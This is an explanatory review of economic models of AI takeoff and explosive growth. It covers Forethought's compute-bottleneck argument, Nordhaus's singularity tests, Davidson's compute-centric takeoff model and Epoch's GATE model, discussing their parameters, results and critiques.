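Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had fallen. If those experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but Forethought sees no sign that it did. More and better researchers may have made up for the missing experiments, but in that case labor would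 have substituted for compute.

Researchers may also be able to learn from smaller experiments. If results from runs a thousandth the size of frontier runs carried over reliably, a company could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu model this as a constant multiplier, which doesn't affect the conditions for an explosion, though a multiplier that kept rising as AI improved would.

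Forethought's most important objection is that better software lets the same hardware run more experiments as well as more AI researchers. Doubling software efficiency then doubles both inputs, which doubles the output of a CES function for any σ, so the condition no longer depends on σ and is again r > 1. But with efficiency gains counted as research input, Ho and Whitfill's data gave an r of only 0.58. The objection also fails if experiments must keep pace with the largest models, because better algorithms make those models more powerful at the same rate as the experiments.

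### Where the models get their values

Few models use Whitfill and Wu's estimates directly. Most take σ from studies of the wider economy, and they apply it to different pairs of things:

| Model | What substitutes for what | σ | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | Tasks in the economy | 0.5 | Capital and labour in the economy |
| GATE | Labour tasks in the economy | 0.61 (0.17–0.83) | Capital and labour in the economy |
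| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Tasks | 0.67 | Capital and labour in the economy |
| Tadepalli | Tasks in AI research | 0.61 (0–0.83) | GATE's value, with a wider range |
| Forethought | Research compute and cognitive labour | 0.83–1 | Judgment |
| Whitfill and Wu | Research compute and staff | 2.58 | Four AI companies |
| Whitfill and Wu | Frontier-scale experiments and staff | −0.10 | Four AI companies |

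GATE's default comes from a study by Knoblach and colleagues, who put the long-run σ for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Epoch converted both ends of that range to ρ, averaged them and reported about −0.65, which corresponds to a σ of 0.61. The average is closer to −0.69, or a σ of 0.59, which lowers the ceiling at 90% automation from about 350 to 290. Averaging the two values of σ directly would have given 0.66 and a ceiling of about 870. Across GATE's full range for ρ, from −5 to −0.2, the ceiling runs from 16 to a million.

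These studies measure how easily companies substitute machines for workers, which isn't obviously the same as how easily one task substitutes for another. In Tadepalli's model the two are equal as long as people do only the tasks that AI can't, which gives some reason to borrow the figure. But nobody has estimated σ for the tasks within AI research, so the model uses a capital-labour estimate that GATE applied to tasks across the economy. Because the model leaves out experiments, its σ describes only how well AI researchers running on a company's chips can replace human ones.

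Forethought doubts that values of σ from the wider economy apply to compute and researchers. Epoch researchers had used Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. Taking ρ as −0.4 and giving compute and labour equal weights, Forethought calculates that unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress only sixfold. It finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible because they could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the system. They could also run smaller experiments, which have no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

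It also points out that the studies typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. And the studies compare different numbers of workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company instead of the median one.

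Forethought also argues that substitution gets easier with time. Companies can't use a sudden influx of labour well until they have reorganised their work, and Forethought thinks AI researchers could reorganise theirs in days or weeks. That speed is plausible, but it isn't clear that reorganising would raise σ all the way to 1. Knoblach and colleagues' estimates are already for the long run, and all are below 1.

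Forethought concludes that ρ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0, with a ceiling of at least 32 times today's pace. That figure depends on the equal weights. With Ho and Whitfill's compute share of 0.67, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would be about 7, which is below the level that Forethought calls implausible. So anyone who accepts both that compute share and Forethought's intuition about the ceiling needs a ρ closer to zero than −0.2.

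Forethought tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks. A software explosion here means that effective training compute (physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency) rises at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) looked for signs that information technology was already replacing other inputs easily enough to speed up growth. In this model, σ is the elasticity of substitution between information capital, such as computers and software, and all other inputs.

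In one simulation, Nordhaus set σ to 1.25, held labour fixed and let the productivity of information capital improve by a steady 10% a year. Economic growth still accelerates because information capital makes up a growing share of the economy. After about 70 years, growth becomes extremely high. By year 80, wages are growing by 200% a year, even though almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

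An economy on this path should show six signs:

- faster productivity growth
- a rising share of income going to capital
- falling prices of capital goods relative to output
- a rapidly rising ratio of capital to output
- a rising share of information capital within total capital
- faster wage growth

Nordhaus ran six tests on American data up to about 2014 and concluded that a singularity was not near. Productivity growth, measured as output growth beyond the growth of inputs, had averaged 1.3% a year since 1949 and was not speeding up. Capital goods were still getting cheaper relative to wages, but no faster than before. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, a commentary on his paper, four of the six tests had the wrong sign.

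Capital's share of income rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year once capital receives 80% of all income. If the trend continued, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years.

Nordhaus also tested how easily consumers substitute one good for another. If they do so easily, they should spend a growing share of their money on goods that are getting cheaper. Across categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012, the share spent on such goods tended to fall. Information goods were an exception, with falling prices and a rising share of spending in every period, although a statistical test on the six categories found no consistent pattern.

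The lack of faster growth is weak evidence that σ is below 1. Nordhaus calculates that if computers make up 2% of consumption, get 10% cheaper each year relative to other goods and have a σ of 1.25, their share reaches 2.6% after a decade, almost exactly as it did after 2000. But consumption growth rises only from 1.20% to 1.26% a year, which is far too small a change to notice in real data. Shares show the effect earlier than growth does, and capital's share of income was rising, as it would if σ were above 1. Nordhaus warns, though, that housing and measurement problems may explain much of that rise.

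## What did the compute-centric takeoff model find?

The returns to research and the elasticity of substitution determine how far automated research can speed itself up, but a forecast also depends on how quickly AI takes over tasks. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, ties that rate to the computation used to train AI. He developed the report's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

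Davidson defines "takeoff" as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include everything the brain does at work, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable, companies could make the necessary changes within a year, and there was enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Companies don't actually have to replace anyone.

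The starting point is already a long way into automation. About half of the world's $100 trillion annual output goes to labour, so AI that could do a fifth of that work would be worth around $10 trillion a year.

### How the loop works

The model's main variable is the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

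The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms. If software becomes ten times as efficient, each physical FLOP counts as ten. The simulation then repeats five steps:

1. The largest training run so far determines which tasks AI can do. With Davidson's best guesses, 10^32 FLOP is enough for 20% of cognitive tasks and 10^36 for all of them.
2. AI takes over those tasks if there are enough chips to run it, which there usually are. The human workers move to the remaining tasks.
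3. Automation raises economic output and the amount of research on chips and software.
4. The extra research improves software and makes computation cheaper, while higher output pays for more of it.
5. The next training run has more effective compute, so AI can do more tasks.

The third step uses a CES function with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of σ = 0.67. When AI can do half the tasks, output at least doubles, and it rises eightfold if AI labour is unlimited. At 75% automation, output rises between 4-fold and 64-fold.

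The full model also reserves some tasks for machines and equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI labour without any extra capital would raise output about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. (*Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of his study, puts the limit for output at about fourfold.) In software research, computing power for experiments plays the role of these machines.

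Davidson assumes a path for investment rather than deriving it from profit calculations. In the model, investors "wake up" when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips then triples every year until it reaches a cap, and total spending on these chips doubles about every three years. Annual growth in research inputs rises from about 4% to 17% for hardware and from 20% to 25% for software.

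### The main inputs

| Input | Definition | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | FLOP needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks, with 2020 algorithms | 10^36 |
| Effective compute gap | Effective compute needed for 100% of tasks, divided by that needed for 20% | 10,000 |
| Returns to software research | Doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research | 1.25 |
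| Returns to hardware research | Doublings of computation per dollar per doubling of cumulative research | 5 |
| Parallelisation penalty | Exponent on research effort, the counterpart of λ | 0.7 |
| Substitution between tasks | σ | 0.67 |

The training requirement comes from Bio Anchors, an earlier Open Philanthropy study by Ajeya Cotra that used the brain and evolution as reference points. The gap is Davidson's own estimate, and he considers anything from 10 to 100 million plausible.

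Davidson's evidence for the gap is indirect. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of about 100,000. Human brain size suggests a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points, so a tenfold increase would add about 120 if one extrapolates "heroically", in his words. An AI model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, which gives a gap of 100.

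An outside reviewer objects to this method in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. Brain size and IQ describe a single scale of ability, whereas AI can be far better than people at one job and useless at another. Estimates based on brain size and IQ therefore give only a minimum for the gap, as do differences between language benchmarks. The reviewer argues that Davidson should have taken the largest of these minimums instead of averaging them, which would make the gap wider and takeoff slower.

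### From eight years to three

Davidson starts with a rough calculation that assumes nobody uses AI to do any work. Giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips covers a factor of ten, and the remaining factor of 1,000 takes about eight years. The full model adds other bottlenecks, which raise the estimate to 12 years. Automation then cuts the estimate to about five years.

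The Monte Carlo analysis ran the model 10,000 times. Each input had a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, where aggressive means faster takeoff. An input had a 50% chance of falling between the conservative value and the best guess, and a 50% chance of falling between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, the distribution was log-uniform, so ranges spanning the same ratio were equally likely. The training requirement had its own distribution, adapted from Bio Anchors.

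Some inputs were correlated. Fast growth in one kind of AI investment usually came with fast growth in the others, and high training requirements tended to come with wide gaps and slower investment growth. Davidson thinks he made the correlations too strong, which exaggerates the extremes. But no input could fall outside its chosen range, which understates them.

He also redrew inputs when they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000 and the median takeoff to around four years. The possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work lowered the median takeoff to about three. The table gives takeoff times in years:

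| Percentile | Whole economy | Hardware and software research | Whole economy, lower training requirement | Davidson's own view, whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 | 20 |

The simulated times include only runs that reach full automation by 2100, which excludes at least a tenth of the runs in the main analysis. The three-year median therefore applies only if full automation arrives this century. The median date for full automation is 2043.

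Takeoff takes longer in AI research because it starts earlier there. By the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it may already do 40% of those in AI research.

Lowering the median training requirement from about 10^36 FLOP to about 10^31 makes the median date earlier, at 2033. It also shortens takeoff, because a smaller total requirement leaves less room for a wide gap, and because the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so companies can scale it up quickly.

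Davidson adjusts the model's results by eye to get his own probabilities. He adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI progress might jump suddenly. He also makes takeoff generally about 30% longer, to allow for delays in deploying AI and moving workers. These adjustments barely change the median but widen the range at both ends.

### Which inputs matter most?

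Davidson moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He ranked their importance for takeoff speed as follows:

1. the training requirement
2. the effective compute gap
3. the parallelisation penalty
4. returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how strongly unautomated tasks hold back research
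7. how far longer thinking time can make up for less training

Returns to software and substitution between tasks, which largely determine whether growth can keep accelerating, rank fourth and sixth in importance. The top two inputs determine how far AI has to improve, and their ranges are very wide. Almost any input would look important if its range were as wide as the gap's, which runs from 10 to 100 million.

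The ranking also depends on the values chosen for the other inputs. The outside reviewer called this potentially misleading and asked for each input's effect to be averaged over all the values the others might take, which is close to what a first-order Sobol index measures. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduces the model's website, describes the analysis as "superficial". The top two inputs would probably stay in place, but the order below them could easily change.

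### What happens to world output?

The main result is how long a transition takes, so it can't be compared directly with a probability of explosive growth. Three years is the median time between two levels of AI ability, whether or not anyone uses that ability.

The model does calculate world output, however. The table gives median doubling times in years, with the last column converting those for output into annual growth:

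| Years before full automation | Computation per dollar | Software | World output | Output growth at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 | 3% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 170% |

Explosive growth means growth of more than 30% a year, which doubles output in less than about 2.6 years. The median run is therefore already growing explosively two years before full automation. The probability of explosive growth may still be 50% or lower, because some runs never reach full automation this century and Davidson warns that the growth figures are probably too high, since the model has no delays in deploying AI.

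Those delays could be long. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a companion post, Davidson guesses that going from actual use in 20% of tasks to more than 95% would take about ten years, provided that AI remains under human control. Workers and companies would resist replacement, and people would be cautious about handing over decisions. The model also omits an effect that would speed up growth. It assumes that AI accelerates only hardware and software research, so automated science doesn't raise productivity in the rest of the economy.

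Davidson thinks that fully automating AI research would more likely than not set off a "software-only singularity", in which software improves faster and faster until total AI output has risen by several powers of ten. This estimate is his judgment, not a share of the 10,000 runs.

### The easy tasks depend on the hard ones

Raising the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP, while keeping 20% automation at 10^32, makes investors in the model wake up about two and a half years earlier. This looks like a mistake, because the change affects only the harder tasks.

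A critic who examined the code found the reason. The model has no separate inputs for tasks below the 20% mark. It calculates their requirements from the training requirement T and the gap G:

| Share of tasks AI can do | FLOP required |
|---|---|
| 100% | T |
| 50% | T/G^(4/7) |
| 20% | T/G |
| 10% | T/G^(8.5/7) |
| 5% | T/G^(9.5/7) |

With the original values, 5% automation needs about 10^30.6 FLOP. With T at 10^39 and G at 10^7, it needs 10^29.5, about a twelfth as much. Widening the spread of difficulty above 20% automatically widens it below 20% too, so the easiest tasks need even less compute.

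The critic rewrote the code so that requirements below 20% depended only on the requirement at 20%. This left the date when investors wake up unchanged but lengthened takeoff from 8.6 years to 11. Davidson argues that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they can reasonably be expected to be bunched together below it too. That may be right, but the Monte Carlo analysis never varies this assumption, so its spread of outcomes doesn't include the uncertainty about it.

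The critic also questioned one of Davidson's main conclusions, that a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner if the training requirement stays the same. In a slower takeoff, useful AI arrives earlier and has more time to speed up research. In the companion post, shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by three years.

This holds in the model when only the gap changes, but whatever widens the gap in the real world may also change other inputs. If AI is hard to fit into existing jobs, for example, the remaining human tasks may also slow research more. When the critic raised the gap to 10^7, lowered σ for research tasks from 0.67 to 0.44, and removed the option of replacing training with longer thinking time, takeoff became slower and full automation came later.

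### Five arguments for longer timelines

*Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (Kannegieter, 2023) argues that full automation will take longer than the model suggests. Most of its arguments concern when full automation will happen more than how long it will take to go from 20% to 100% automation.

The model treats computing power and algorithms as the inputs to AI and leaves out data. Kannegieter expects AI-generated text to contaminate training data, while lawsuits and publishers restrict access to the rest. Davidson agreed that data problems could slow progress but said AI-generated data might eventually be better than random internet text.

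Kannegieter also doubts that more computing power could enable 2020-era methods to reason abstractly about unfamiliar situations. Davidson answered that this ability might come with scale, though full automation might need new algorithms, perhaps for memory. The evidence in the review came from GPT-4 and earlier systems. Language models have since become much better at abstract reasoning tests, so Kannegieter's argument is weaker than it was in 2023.

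The third argument is that automation may be profitable without raising output as much as the model assumes. If a trader brings in $150,000 a year for a bank and is paid $100,000, a program that brings in $140,000 and needs no salary is more profitable, even though it produces less. The trader may also struggle to find equally productive work. Davidson strongly agreed that his assumptions about output were "aggressive and unrealistic", but thought they made little difference to AI progress, which depends more on the share of output that people invest in AI. They could still matter if slower growth delayed the point at which investors recognize AI's potential. This is a large concession for forecasts of explosive growth, because they rely directly on the model's output figures.

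The most technical dispute is about λ. Kannegieter cites a 2020 study by Tamay Besiroglu, which estimates that doubling the impact of a team of 10 AI researchers would take another 2,060 researchers, implying a λ of about 0.13. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 in the model delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried the same change with other settings and got a delay of two or three years.

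Davidson gave three replies:

- Salaries rise when a field grows quickly, so research spending grows faster than the number of researchers. He had already allowed for this when choosing how fast research inputs grow.
- New human researchers may be less able on average than those already in the field, but additional copies of an AI system are not.
- If parallel work is inefficient, a company can run fewer copies at higher speed.

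Kokotajlo made the related point that if AI writes all the code and every researcher works twice as fast, nobody is duplicating anyone's work, but the model's formula applies the same penalty as if the number of researchers had doubled. These replies suggest that a λ of 0.1 is too low for AI researchers, but they don't show that 0.7 is right.

Kannegieter estimates that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would set progress back by about 20 months, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Davidson didn't mention this in his reply, which focused on points of disagreement. A supply shock would delay full automation, but it would lengthen takeoff only if it happened between 20% and 100% automation.

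### Is effective compute a single quantity?

The outside reviewer questioned the multiplication in the model's first equation. It treats better software as worth a fixed multiple of computing power, so an improvement that halves the computing power needed for a small training run also halves it for a huge one. The reviewer cited a comparison of the transformer with an older design, the LSTM, in which the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Extending that pattern from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP would make the transformer's advantage about 150 times larger than a fixed multiple implies. This is a very long extrapolation from small experiments, but several such improvements would bring full automation much closer.

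The reviewer also thought that a new prompting method or design might suddenly take AI to full automation, which a model of smooth progress cannot represent. Davidson put the chance of a jump of more than ten years of progress at once around human level at about 6%.

### What has dated and what has lasted

Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubled every 2.5 years before AI began to help, and called this conservative. Epoch AI later estimated a doubling time of 8 months for language models, which is more than three times as fast. Davidson had calculated that a more aggressive assumption would bring full automation forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff.

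His growth rates for research now look low too, at least for the leading companies. Even after investors recognize AI's potential, the model has software research inputs growing by only 25% a year, while OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. A single company can grow much faster than its field, so this comparison exaggerates the error.

The two errors largely cancel in the estimate of returns to software research. The simple ratio of those two growth rates is 1.22, close to Davidson's 1.25. This ratio ignores computing power, so the agreement only weakly supports his figure, but it does suggest that the model's pace is more outdated than its estimate of these returns.

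No one has yet measured the effective compute gap directly. Even so, Epoch AI's GATE kept the link between effective compute and the share of tasks that AI can do, and placed it in a fuller model of the economy. The AI Futures model, a later simulation of AI research, kept the feedback from automated research to better AI.

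## Why does Epoch's GATE model find explosive growth so readily?

GATE rests on an argument that Erdil and Besiroglu made two years earlier. Labour is the one major input to production that investment can't multiply. A company can spend its profits on more machines, but no amount of spending will double the human workforce within a year. AI that could do everything workers do would remove this limit, and most standard growth models then produce explosive growth.

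In the first version of the argument, output is

Y = A·K^d

where A is technology, K stands for every input that investment can increase, and doubling K multiplies output by 2^d. Research raises A, with returns r. Suppose investment doubles both K and all the research done so far. Output then rises by a factor of 2^(d+r). If that factor is above 2, each doubling of inputs pays for more than the next one, and growth accelerates. The condition is therefore d + r > 1.

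For the American economy, Erdil and Besiroglu use an r of about 0.32. Today K contains only capital and d is about 0.3, so r + d is about 0.62 and doubling the inputs raises output by about 54%. Once AI can do all the work, K also includes labour and d rises to about 1. The sum is then about 1.32, and doubling the inputs multiplies output by about 2.5. An r of 0.32 would be far too low for a software explosion on fixed hardware, but here the economy also builds more machines and AI workers.

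The condition still holds if d is as low as 0.68, though d could fall below that if land, energy or some other input that is hard to expand limits production. Lower estimates of r for the American economy, 0.25 to 0.27, only raise this threshold to about 0.75.

The second version needs no research. In this model, AI workers cost $15,000 each, and a saving rate of 20% is enough for growth of 30% a year. For any saving rate s, growth reaches 30% if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7). The $15,000 figure assumes that matching a person takes 10^15 operations a second. If it takes 10^16, an AI worker costs $150,000, and people would have to invest everything they produce to reach 30% growth. But the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, which would bring the cost down to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

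The cost of robots is a bigger problem for this version. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot at around $100,000 but leave it out of the calculation. If every AI worker needed a robot, the same formula would require a saving rate of 83%. Many jobs need no robot, and robots would get cheaper, but we can be confident in the low saving rate only for AI that works without a body.

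### Objections that share an assumption

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections. They think regulation, scarce inputs such as land, slow automation, AI that is hard to control, and errors in official statistics are each unlikely to block explosive growth, and they rate the other four as very unlikely to. Even so, they conclude that explosive growth this century is only about as likely as not, given AI that can do nearly all work. They consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low.

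The paper's introduction gives the same even odds that automation and explosive growth will both happen, which would imply a probability of explosive growth given automation well above 50%. The conclusion's conditional estimate is the better one to use, because the paper doesn't argue for the unconditional claim. That estimate, 50%, is 20 points higher than Davidson's 30%, which has a similar condition.

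Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the objections to explosive growth are correlated, partly because many of them depend on a low elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. This correlation lowers the chance that at least one objection holds. If five independent objections each had a 20% chance of blocking explosive growth, the chance that at least one did so would be 67%. If all five depended on the same fact, it could be as low as 20%.

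Regulation, unreliable AI and a preference for human service would all leave some tasks to people. If a quarter of tasks stay human, output can rise only eightfold when σ is 1/3, but about a hundredfold when σ is 0.7. An eightfold rise is explosive if it happens within about eight years but not if it takes twenty, while a hundredfold rise is enough for 17 years of growth at 30%. A higher σ therefore weakens all of these objections. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that the objections depend even more on how much large numbers of AI systems can achieve by thinking, since very capable systems would find ways around most bottlenecks.

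### How GATE works

GATE simulates two of these mechanisms, the fast-growing stock of AI workers and the surge in output as AI takes over more tasks. It leaves out the feedback from general research, because A stays constant. Each simulated year has six steps:

1. **Investment.** An imaginary planner divides world output, initially $110 trillion, between consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, hardware research and software research.
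2. **Hardware.** New chips add to the stock of computing power, and about 30% of the stock wears out each year. Rapid expansion is expensive. At the default settings, adding chips at a rate of half the existing stock a year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and adding them at a rate of the whole stock costs ten times the normal price.
3. **Research.** Better hardware makes new chips cheaper for the computing power they provide. Better software makes every chip more productive, including those already installed.
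4. **Automation.** The planner spends some of the effective compute on training. A larger training run lets AI do a larger share of tasks.
5. **AI workers.** The rest of the effective compute runs AI systems on the tasks they can do. People move to the remaining tasks.
6. **Output.** AI and human labour combine with capital to produce next year's output, and the planner divides it up again.

The research step uses the idea production function with money as the input. For software efficiency S and research spending I, the growth rate is

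c·S^(−β)·I^λ × (log S_max − log S)/(log S_max − log S_0)

The last factor starts at 1 and falls to zero as software approaches its limit, S_max. With the default limit of 10,000 times today's efficiency, a hundredfold improvement halves this factor, on top of the slowdown from S^(−β).

In *GATE*, Epoch sets λ to 0.14 and β to 0.32, so r is only 0.44. This is consistent with the higher estimates for AI research, because Epoch starts from an r of 1.25 for researchers and assumes that 1% more spending buys 0.35% more research. One table in the paper gives λ as 0.0625, apparently because someone swapped the default with the lower end of the range.

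In GATE, AI can do 10% of tasks until effective compute reaches about 10^30.6 FLOP. The share then rises by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, reaching 100% at 10^36.5 FLOP. This transition spans a larger range of compute than the Full Takeoff Model's, so a narrow gap doesn't explain GATE's explosive results. Longer thinking time also lets a system do tasks that would otherwise require up to about 300 times as much training compute.

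The model also assumes that easier tasks take much less computation. Doing a year of human work takes 10^15 FLOP on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The computing power available for running AI at the start of 2025, about 10^28 FLOP a year, could therefore do the work of 20 billion people on a task at the 30% mark, but of only 10,000 on the hardest task. Early in the transition, AI labour is close to unlimited on any task that AI has fully mastered.

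The output equation is

Y = A·K^0.35·N^0.65

Here K is ordinary capital. N is the combined output of all labour tasks, which GATE calculates with a CES function and a default substitution parameter ρ of −0.65 (σ ≈ 0.61). An optional third input represents land and natural resources, but its default weight is zero.

GATE's planner chooses the investments that maximise a typical household's long-run well-being, discounting the future by 5% a year. Unless the user adds uncertainty, the planner knows from the start exactly when more compute will automate more tasks, so it pays for chips and research long before they produce much.

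### Explosive growth before full automation

Epoch's announcement of *GATE* reported growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% during the transition, or roughly 6% to 60% a year. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that, at the default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. It reaches 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do about 50–70%.

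They were surprised that it happened so early, but a rough calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose AI labour is unlimited on every task that AI can do, ordinary capital stays fixed and people move to the remaining tasks. With the default ρ, automation then makes output grow at a rate of

1.65 × (share of tasks automated each year) ÷ (share of tasks still left to people)

If AI takes over 8% of all tasks each year, output grows by 21% a year when 30% of tasks are automated and by 30% a year when half are. Growth is faster at the later stage because people are concentrated on fewer tasks, so automating each further task relieves a larger part of the bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same point in response to the objection that automation will be slow, arguing that even a steady pace of automation produces most of its growth near the end.

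The required pace isn't extreme by the standards of AI. To automate 8% of tasks a year, effective training compute must grow about 3.4-fold a year. In justifying the default settings, Epoch assumes that on current trends training compute grows 100,000-fold in a decade, or 3.2-fold a year, before any gains from better software.

GATE's weak point is its assumption that companies use AI on a task as soon as AI can do it. If they automate only 2% of tasks a year, growth is about 7% when half of tasks are automated, and it doesn't reach 30% until people do just 13% of tasks, almost 40 years after the start. Growth still becomes explosive, but only at the end of a long transition.

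### How strong would the bottlenecks have to be?

Potlogea and Ho write that much stronger bottlenecks between tasks typically don't prevent the acceleration. They cite an appendix to the GATE paper, but it only explains the default for ρ and its range of −5 to −0.2. It doesn't report growth rates for lower values.

The rough calculation can fill some of the gap. The table shows annual growth from automation alone if AI takes over 8% of tasks a year, including cases where workers can't leave the tasks that AI has automated:

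| Bottleneck | Workers | 30% automated | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (ρ = −0.65) | Move | 21% | 30% | 55% | 270% |
| Default (ρ = −0.65) | Stay | 12% | 17% | 31% | 120% |
| Strongest (ρ = −5) | Move | 9% | 13% | 23% | 87% |
| Strongest (ρ = −5) | Stay | 1.5% | 2% | 3.5% | 11% |

If workers can move between tasks, lowering ρ to the bottom of Epoch's range cuts growth by about half in most cases. It can't do much more, because moving people into the remaining tasks raises output there even when tasks can't substitute for each other at all. If workers can't move, the same change in ρ nearly eliminates the acceleration, and growth doesn't reach 30% until AI does 96% of tasks.

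That combination is extreme, because nobody expects every displaced worker to stay idle permanently, and ρ = −5 corresponds to a σ of 0.17, well below Knoblach and colleagues' range for the whole economy. With the lowest σ in that range, 0.45, and immobile workers, growth would still reach 30% at 84% automation. These figures leave out the growth of ordinary capital and hold the pace of automation fixed, although a planner who expected smaller gains would presumably invest less.

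GATE has three optional add-ons that slow growth:

- **The R&D wedge** makes the planner underestimate the returns to research, since companies capture only part of the benefit.
- **Investor uncertainty** makes the planner unsure how far automation can go.
- **Labour frictions** keep workers in the tasks they started with.

Potlogea and Ho switch on all three. They reduce the perceived effect of research spending by a factor of ten and have the planner put a 50% chance on automation stopping at 30% of tasks. When AI can do 40% of tasks, world output still grows by 12% a year, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia in the 20th century. Growth becomes explosive around full automation.

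This scenario is a good test of whether cautious investors and immobile workers would prevent the explosion on their own, but it keeps ρ at its default, so it doesn't test the worst case in the table. In the uncertainty add-on, AI can eventually do every task whatever the planner believes, so the investors' doubts are always wrong. The add-on can delay automation, but it can't produce a world in which AI stops improving once it can do 30% of tasks. Results for growth near full automation therefore apply only if full automation is possible.

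Giving land or other natural resources a role in production would slow growth more than a reader might expect from their place in the model. At the top of Epoch's range, these inputs have a weight of 0.3, which lowers the weight on labour tasks from 0.65 to 0.35. Each automated task then adds only 54% as much growth as it would without them. GATE also has no general technological progress to make better use of land, so growth must eventually slow even after full automation.

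### What GATE got wrong about 2025

The default simulation has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They developed the add-ons partly to moderate such results.

The model also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. According to the GATE paper, major AI companies spent about $200 billion on computing in 2024, and the world normally saves about 27% of its output. The model's planner therefore invests over a hundred times as much as those companies spent, and nearly as much as the whole world saves in a year.

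The planner invests the $25 trillion because AI that did all human work would produce at least the $50 trillion a year that workers now earn. Getting that output even a few years sooner can justify an enormous investment today, though the first years of spending produce little.

Potlogea and Ho tried to explain why real investors behave so differently from those in the model. The R&D wedge barely changes investment in 2025, presumably because it affects research and not chip purchases. Adding investor uncertainty lowers AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still more than $16 trillion. They also mention future taxes, regulation, the cost of robots and investors' reluctance to believe in unfamiliar outcomes, but say the main cause is hard to identify.

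They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they acknowledge that investors may see flaws in the model. The second explanation deserves at least as much weight, because the announcement three months earlier had attributed a similar figure, nearly $20 trillion, to the assumption that AI can replace workers without robots or other equipment. If that assumption is the cause, the gap reflects a flaw in GATE more than a mistake by investors.

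The error affects dates more than the link between automation and growth. A planner who spends a quarter of world output on AI will reach 30% automation much too early. But growth at that point depends on how quickly AI is taking over tasks, and the rough calculation requires only a pace close to the existing trend in training compute. So even if the 23% figure for 2027 is badly wrong, automating half of all tasks could still make growth explosive.

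### What the model leaves out

Sceptics object that GATE omits delays in adopting AI, robots for manual tasks and market power. Dominant companies could restrict the supply of AI workers to keep prices high, which would slow output growth. The GATE paper adds that training data may run out, and that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. That range is mostly below the 10^30.6 FLOP at which automation begins to increase, though better software and longer thinking time could make up some of the difference.

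Epoch AI also published a largely favourable review by the economist Ben Golub, whose main concern is that the model holds ρ fixed. AI may help experienced workers at first and then replace them or become their manager, so how well people and AI substitute for each other will probably change during the transition. Golub thinks that many of the model's qualitative results might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed widely across the economy. This is a more serious objection than saying ρ should be a lower constant, because growth would then be slower at every stage but would still accelerate.

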